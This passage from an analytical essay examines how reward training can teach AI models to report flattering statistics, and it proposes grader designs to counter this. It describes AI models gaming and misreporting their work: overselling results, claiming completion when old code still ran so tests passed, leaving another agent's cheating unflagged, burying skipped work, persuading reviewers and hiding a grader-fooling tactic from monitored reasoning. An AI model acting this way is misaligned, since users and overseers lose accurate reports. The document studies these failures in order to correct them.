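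Preregistration prevents a writer from choosing a metric because of how it came out, but it doesn't ensure that the metric is a good one. If the analyst had registered the win rate before the ticket test, Report A would pass the item on fixing the metric in advance, and its headline would mislead the manager just as much. The preregistered plan needs its own review, preferably by someone who knows what decision the result will inform.

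### Legitimate choices that a fixed rubric would punish

An analyst can have good reasons to depart from a standard set of figures. If the company were paid only for beating a rival, the 70% would be the right headline and Report B would lead with the wrong number. A heart trial that ranks its outcomes has no mean difference to report. In an exploratory analysis, there may be no decision yet and so no threshold. A grader that applied all eight items mechanically would mark down competent work in each case. Luo and colleagues' auditor wrongly flagged many cases of metric misuse, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

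Making the rubric depend on the request partly solves this problem. The person who asks for the report can state the decision, the threshold and the consequences of an error, and the grader can check whether the headline figure suits that decision. The rubric can also require an extra figure instead of forbidding the chosen one. The company with the rival could lead with 70% and add a clause saying that the mean saving was 1.2 seconds.

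If the grader allows exceptions, writers can argue for them, and language models are good at producing plausible reasons. A model that reports the win rate instead of the mean could explain that means are sensitive to outliers, which is true and often a sound reason. The grader should give that reason more weight if the plan included it before the data arrived, but should still ask for the mean. If a clock error has distorted the mean, the writer can report the mean with and without the affected ticket.

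## How training can reward or penalise flattering figures

Developers can also use a grader's scores to train the model that writes the reports. In reinforcement learning, they have the model attempt the same task several times, score each attempt, and adjust the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If reports that look more impressive score higher, the model will learn to write them, even if nobody wants it to.

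In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that this has already happened. Greenblatt describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. The account draws mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several tasks at once. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. In its report, it called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". The old versions did remain, but the existing tests passed only because they still ran the old code.

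In another case, several agents worked on the same problem and one got a much better score by cheating. Greenblatt asked a model to merge the solutions and describe how they differed. Its summary contained enough detail for a careful reader to spot the cheating but didn't flag it. When Greenblatt asked directly about the cheating, the model confirmed it at once.

Greenblatt mostly blames how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. A reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* explains that if a grader can't tell success from the appearance of success, both earn the same reward, and the appearance usually takes less work. This behaviour need not involve a plan to deceive. Greenblatt thinks it comes mostly from a jumble of learned habits, and has not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie.

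Flattering statistics should be easy for training to reward. If a report says that a new support tool won on 70% of tickets, a grader can check that figure in seconds. To judge whether the manager reading the report needed the mean saving instead, the grader needs information about how the manager will use the report.

But this is one user's experience, and it is unusual because Greenblatt often gives agents very difficult work and leaves them to run unsupervised for a long time, which probably makes the problems more common. Many of the examples could also reflect the agents' lack of skill. None involves a choice between a relative change and an absolute difference, so it is an inference that agents that oversell their work would also choose flattering statistics.

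Opus 4.7 came out a few days after the essay, and one person who replied to the essay found it better at finishing its work. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but expected similar ones to persist where experts disagree and checking is very hard. Lee and colleagues' audit found fewer contradicted numbers from Opus 5.5 than from Opus 5, which fits the first part of that forecast. Flattering statistics may decline more slowly, because customers who don't notice a misleading figure are unlikely to complain about it.

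### Four possible causes

Even if models do favour flattering figures, rewards are only one possible reason. A model could also have copied the habit from human authors, lack the skill to choose a better figure, or be giving the user the headline they asked for. These causes predict different patterns:

| Cause | Where flattering figures should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for apparent success | In work that is hard to check, and more after reward training than before | Graders that can tell a good result from a good-looking one |
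| Imitation of human texts | In genres where people write that way, even before reward training | Better examples, or a request for a plainer genre |
| Lack of statistical skill | No more often than figures that undersell a result | A hint about the purpose of the figure, or a more capable model |
| Compliance with the request | When the user wants good news; a user who wants bad news should get the reverse | A neutral request |

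There is some evidence for each of the last three. Many medical abstracts give only relative figures, so a model could easily learn the habit from them. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, adding a little context corrected most of two models' mistakes, which points to a lack of skill. Balani and Panda's model rejected a sound finding when told to look only for faults, which fits compliance.

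The best evidence for the first cause is Owen and Bye's test, in which two agents recognised that repeated runs would inflate their scores and then barely mentioned the reruns or left them out. Lack of skill can't explain this, but compliance might, because the agents had a score to beat.

In a reply to Greenblatt, the head of a software security company gave another example: models that scan a program and find no real flaws tend to report harmless features as flaws, such as the lack of a login on a service that was never meant to have one. These findings are worthless, even though the models describe the features accurately. The models may have learned that reports with findings score well, or they may be taking a request to find flaws literally. In a security scan, the impressive result is finding a flaw, which makes the product look bad. An experimenter testing the reward explanation therefore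 has to work out which result would have impressed the grader, and can't assume it is the one that makes the product look good.

Developers could distinguish between the causes by saving copies of one model before, during and after its reward training, and running the experiment on relative and absolute figures with each copy. If rewards are responsible, the flattery score F should rise during training. If imitation is responsible, F should already be above zero in the first copy. If the cause is lack of skill, F should be near zero throughout, and if it is compliance, F should be near zero whenever the request is neutral.

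The causes can also reinforce each other. Another person who replied to Greenblatt pointed out that people in large organisations hide mistakes too, since employers promote those who seem competent. If so, similar rewards partly shaped the human texts that models imitate.

### A small model of the incentive

Suppose a grader's score for a sentence is

score = u + λs,

where u is how useful the sentence is to the reader, s is how impressive it sounds, and λ is the weight the grader gives to impressiveness. For the ticket test, a plain sentence might be "The tool saves 1.2 seconds per ticket, less than the 2 seconds needed to pay for retraining", and a flattering one "The tool is faster on 70% of tickets". With invented values for u and s, the scores are:

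| Sentence | u | s | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.30 |

The two sentences score equally when 1.0 + 0.1λ = 0.4 + 0.9λ, at λ = 0.75. Above that value, training favours the flattering sentence, although the grader still gives usefulness some weight.

Developers don't have to choose λ or even know that it exists. It is above zero whenever a grader gives higher scores for impressiveness, as the model reviewers did in Li and colleagues' experiment with rewritten papers.

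A developer could add a penalty P for reports that an auditor flags as misleading. If the auditor flags a share d of flattering sentences and wrongly flags a share f of plain ones, the plain sentence wins when

P > (λΔs − Δu)/(d − f),

where Δs is the flattering sentence's advantage in impressiveness and Δu is the plain sentence's advantage in usefulness. At λ = 1 the numerator is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With 50% detection and 10% false alarms, the penalty has to exceed 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

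The required penalty grows quickly as the auditor becomes less accurate. In the earlier version of Luo and colleagues' study, an auditor with the logs and code caught 76% of projects that misused a metric and wrongly flagged 29% of sound ones. If those rates also held for flattering sentences, a penalty of 0.43 would be enough. An auditor with only the paper caught 42% and wrongly flagged 44%. At those rates, the penalty would fall slightly more often on plain sentences than on flattering ones, so increasing it would strengthen the incentive to flatter.

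### Experiments on training for approval

In two experiments, researchers trained models to win approval and then measured what else changed. Both experiments used small models, and neither examined how models choose between accurate statistics.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human judgements. They trained one model of 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a separate model that had learned to predict people's ratings. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests. People then judged whether the outputs were right, with three minutes for each answer and ten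 for each program.

| Share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

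The trained question-answering model defended wrong answers with invented statistics and with selected quotations from the passage. The quotations are more like a flattering statistic, because a reader who checks them will find they are real.

These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that much of the effect may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

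In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 different people. The simpler training method trained the model to write more like the version that most of the 20 preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the 20 people's comments.

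After training, GPT-4o looked for false or harmful content. Such content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The abstract's main figures are relative changes with no baselines, but El and Zou give the underlying rates in their results:

| Measure | Model and method | Before | After | Absolute difference | Relative change |
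|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | +0.32 points | +14.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen, simpler method | 5.70% | 6.97% | +1.27 points | +22.3% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | +3.13 points | +188.6% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama, text feedback | 7.78% | 5.53% | −2.25 points | −28.9% |

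The abstract includes the first three relative changes but not the fall for Llama. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in 1,000.

The abstract reports that 14.0% alongside a "6.3% increase in sales", but the 6.3% is the number of percentage points by which a win rate exceeded 50%. The trained model's pitches won 56.3% of comparisons with the untrained model's. The two figures also come from different training methods. The method that raised misrepresentation by 14.0% had a win rate of 55.9%, a gain of 5.9 percentage points, compared with 0.32 points more misrepresentation. In relative terms, the win rate rose by 12% from the 50% baseline, close to the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation. El and Zou describe the harms as disproportionate to the gains. That holds in relative terms for Qwen's social media posts, but for these pitches the harm looks larger mainly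 because the abstract gives it as a relative increase and gives the gain in percentage points.

The gain in persuasiveness seems to be real. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product description in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

Most of the harmful content in El and Zou's examples was fabricated. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and one post raised a death toll from 78 to 80. Another pitch advertised "high-quality materials", which is closer to flattery because it is vague and favourable but not clearly false. Penalising only falsehoods might push a model from inventing figures towards choosing flattering true ones, though neither experiment tested this.

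Keeping the majority's choice also amplifies mild preferences. Cochrane's review of experiments on readers implies that a random reader of a relative figure is more persuaded than a random reader of the absolute one about 68% of the time. Suppose that each grader prefers the relative version with that probability, and that training makes the model write like the winners. If a share q of its reports use only relative figures and such a report beats an absolute one with probability w, the share after one round is

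q² + 2q(1 − q)w.

If the share starts at one half, a single grader with w = 0.68 raises it to 59% after one round and 87% after five. The majority of 20 independent graders prefers the relative version about 95% of the time, with ties settled by a coin flip, and this raises the share to 90% after two rounds. Adding graders reduces the effect of random disagreement but not of a shared preference, so the training signal becomes more one-sided. Graders that are all the same model playing different people are not independent, so the true amplification could be weaker.

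### Rubrics as rewards

A developer can use scores from a grading rubric as a training reward. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* with Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a coding agent. In each task, Faraday receives a scientific paper with one figure removed and has an hour to reproduce that figure by running real experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 grades the attempt by inspecting the code, the logs and the original figure. It gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria: visual match, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, effort and scientific integrity. The reward is the average of these scores.

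Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out tasks, but its average improvement on the held-out tasks was 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

Falck and colleagues say Faraday avoids shortcuts that would flatter its results. In one task, it repeated each measurement five times and reported the spread, while the best GPT-5.5 attempt ran each one once and gave no uncertainty. They picked such examples from the tasks where Faraday led by the most. Across the training tasks, Faraday scored about the same as Claude on scientific integrity, and its lead came mainly from more thorough experiments and better support for the paper's claims.

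Averaging also lets an agent make up for dishonesty with higher scores elsewhere. A shortcut that lowers the integrity score by half a point reduces the reward by 0.1, but the agent offsets that loss if the same shortcut raises each of the other four scores by 0.125. A developer can avoid this by multiplying the other scores by the integrity score.

Falck and colleagues hid the rubric from Faraday so that it would not write to the criteria. This helps, but the rewards still carry information about the rubric, and over hundreds of training steps a model can learn what the grader rewards without seeing it. The grader also agreed with itself much more closely than with human experts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, its repeated rankings agreed at 0.66, but its agreement with the experts was 0.19. Two experts agreed with each other at only 0.30. The comparison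 used tasks on which two versions of the grader disagreed, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary tasks.

In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times in response to the grader's feedback, in an attempt to improve GPT-5.5 through instructions alone. The final prompt includes rules about honest figures, which were not part of Faraday's reward. It forbids cropping a graph to a favourable section or putting the original paper's scale on the axes of a smaller experiment. It also requires the writer to take every number in the report from the final files. These rules would prevent some misleading graphs, but none requires the writer to give an absolute difference or a baseline.

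The rewritten prompt did not score meaningfully better overall than the original. That isn't good evidence against the honesty rules, because according to the prompt, figure honesty is "largely solved" and most of the remaining losses come from the experiments. However, instructions can have unexpected effects. Peters and Chin-Yee's request to avoid inaccuracies made most models generalise more.

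### Confessions

OpenAI has tried a training method, published in December 2025, in which the model answers a request and then writes a confession, a report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The grader scores the confession only for honesty, and an admission doesn't lower the reward for the answer.

This removes one reason for a model to hide a flaw. In ordinary training, a model that discloses a shortcut helps the grader find it. The prompt in Falck and colleagues' study even warns that disclosure earns no credit on the score for following the method. Greenblatt's experience suggests that models often have flaws to disclose. When asked whether it had followed all the instructions, a model that had just reported success would typically answer immediately that it had not.

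The wording of the question would matter for flattering statistics. A model that wrote "faster on 70% of tickets" could truthfully answer yes if asked whether every number in its report was correct. A better question is "Which true figure would be most likely to change the reader's decision, and is it in the headline?" For the ticket tool, that figure is the mean saving of 1.2 seconds, and a grader with the data can check it.

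A confession can cover only the problems a model detects. If the model chose the win rate because it didn't take the decision into account, its confession may be honest but still omit the problem. Because the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, the flattering headline still receives 1.30 against 1.10 in the small model. The manager benefits only if someone passes the confession on or uses it to correct the report.

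### Rewarding a report by its reader's forecast

A developer could also reward a report for what its reader comes to believe. After reading the ticket report, a reader states the probability p that the tool saves at least 2 seconds per ticket. Let θ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Under the Brier rule, a common proper scoring rule, the writer earns

1 − (p − θ)².

The tool saves only 1.2 seconds, so θ = 0. If the headline "faster on 70% of tickets" leads the reader to say 80%, the writer's reward is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If a plainer report leads the reader to say 10%, the reward is 0.99. If the reader saw no report and said 50%, the reward would be 0.75, which is still higher than the reward for the flattering report.

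The rule also discourages underselling, which a penalty for hype would not. Suppose the writer believes that the tool meets the threshold with probability q. Its expected reward is

1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the reader, and it is smallest when p = q. The writer therefore does best on average by bringing the reader to its own belief, not to a more optimistic or pessimistic one. If the writer's belief is wrong, however, the rule rewards it for passing on the mistake until the outcomes correct it.

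In the small model, a developer could add this reward to the existing score with a weight k. The reward is 0.63 higher for the plain report than for the flattering one (0.99 − 0.36), so the plain report overcomes its 0.2-point disadvantage once k exceeds 0.32. This method requires a question that matters, a known answer and a reader whose forecasts resemble those of the people the report is for, but it doesn't require an auditor to decide which statistics are misleading.

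This reward appears to be untested on data reports, but there is evidence that proper scoring rules can train a model's own forecasts. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a test of how well models weigh biological evidence. Each problem gives a hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain cell line, and up to 16 results from related experiments. The model then states the probability that the direct experiment supported the hypothesis.

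Without special training, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could rank the hypotheses fairly well. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, they gave the supported one the higher probability about 74% and 75% of the time, respectively. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than those of a forecaster who always said 50%, because the hypotheses were supported more often than the models predicted. This underconfidence, as Igoe and colleagues call it, is the opposite of overselling, at least when a model judges other people's experiments.

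The low forecasts may partly reflect the test's design, since exactly half the hypotheses were supported. In many real searches most candidates fail, so a low starting estimate could be sensible there. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies) but made their rankings worse.

Igoe and colleagues then trained versions of a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two versions stated a probability in words and were trained on the Brier reward. A third gave its probability through a separate numerical output and was trained on a different proper scoring rule. All three beat the constant 50% forecast in all three fields of biology. The third version scored 0.823 on the scale where the constant forecast scores 0.75. The two trained on the Brier reward were better calibrated, with an average gap of about 3 percentage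 points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

The skill transferred only partly to new fields. When Igoe and colleagues trained the third version on two fields and tested it on the remaining one, it reached between 26% and 70% of the fully trained model's performance. Its probabilities stayed on a sensible scale, but it ranked the hypotheses less well.

EDB-Bio rewards a model for its own forecast, not for how its writing affects readers. A model could therefore learn to forecast that an effect is probably too small to matter and still lead its report with the win rate. This training may be more directly useful for producing a model that reads and scores reports. The models in EDB-Bio tended to overreact to each new piece of evidence and were sensitive to the order of the evidence, so a model reader without this training could penalise a fair report because of the reader's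 own errors.

### Hedging, buried figures and gaming the grader

A penalty for misleading reports can teach a model to avoid definite claims. The small model shows this if we add a vague sentence, such as "The tool may affect handling times in some cases", with a usefulness of 0.3 and an impressiveness of 0.1. At λ = 1 and without a penalty, it scores 0.40, below the plain sentence's 1.10. Suppose the auditor catches 32% of flattering sentences and wrongly flags 25% of plain ones, the rates Luo and colleagues found for results selected after the fact when the auditor saw only the paper. A penalty of 3 is then just enough for the plain sentence to beat the flattering one, by 0.35 to 0.34. If the auditor never flags the vague sentence, it still scores 0.40 and beats both.

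The reader-forecast reward handles hedging better. A vague report that leaves the reader at 50% earns 0.75, while a clear report that brings the reader to 10% earns 0.99. If the evidence is evenly balanced, leaving the reader at 50% is the best the writer can do, so the rule doesn't punish justified uncertainty. In Greenblatt's experience, the models usually hedge too little and almost never express doubt about the quality of their own work.

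Burying the important figure is a subtler response. Greenblatt found that models often did mention skipped work, but in a limitations section whose wording hid the fact that they had simply left it out. Suppose a writer keeps the 70% headline and puts the mean saving in an appendix, for a usefulness of 0.5 and an impressiveness of 0.9. If the auditor flags such reports only 20% of the time, and otherwise catches 50% of flattering reports and wrongly flags 10% of plain ones, a penalty of 0.6 gives these average scores:

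| Report | Score before penalty | Average penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.10 | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Flattering | 1.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Flattering headline, mean in appendix | 1.40 | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The penalty makes plain reporting better than open flattery, but burying the mean beats both. The penalty would have to exceed 3 to change that.

A model reader might not solve this, because it reads the appendix as easily as the headline and many managers don't. The developer could collect one forecast after the headline and another after the full report. If the buried mean corrects the reader's forecast from 80% to 10%, the two forecasts score 0.36 and 0.99. If 70% of real readers stop at the headline, the report's score should be 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.55, which is less than the 0.75 for no report.

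Models may also learn to persuade a particular grader. Greenblatt found that confident write-ups often persuaded reviewing models, occasionally even when the reviewers' instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. The reviewers' judgement also seemed worse when agents had used regular reviews to decide what to do next. Greenblatt suspects that work shaped to satisfy one reviewer tends to satisfy others too, so switching graders after training may protect less than it appears to.

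Another reply to Greenblatt describes a small training game in which a model had to link words through common phrases. The model could fool its grader by insisting that uncommon phrases were very common. It usually didn't mention this tactic in its written reasoning, so a developer who monitored the reasoning could miss it.

Forecast rewards can also be gamed. If the only question will predictably be about the mean saving, the writer can score well by stating that figure clearly and omitting that 30% of tickets now run over the contract's time limit. The developer can prevent this by drawing questions at random after the writer has finished, including some about harms. A model reader may also not make the mistakes that people make, such as overlooking the baseline behind a relative figure. Occasionally having people make the forecasts would show whether reports that inform the model reader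 also inform people.

It is still difficult to find out the truth. It is known exactly in simulated data, as in Gunsilius and colleagues' employment trial, where the programme had no effect. For real decisions, someone who replied to Greenblatt suggested waiting for the outcome and using it as a training signal. Three months after buying the support tool, the company could compare its handling times with the forecast its manager made from the report. This works only if the company can separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes, such as new staff or a busier season. The method also needs results from companies that decided not to buy, or the model will learn only from reports that led to a purchase.
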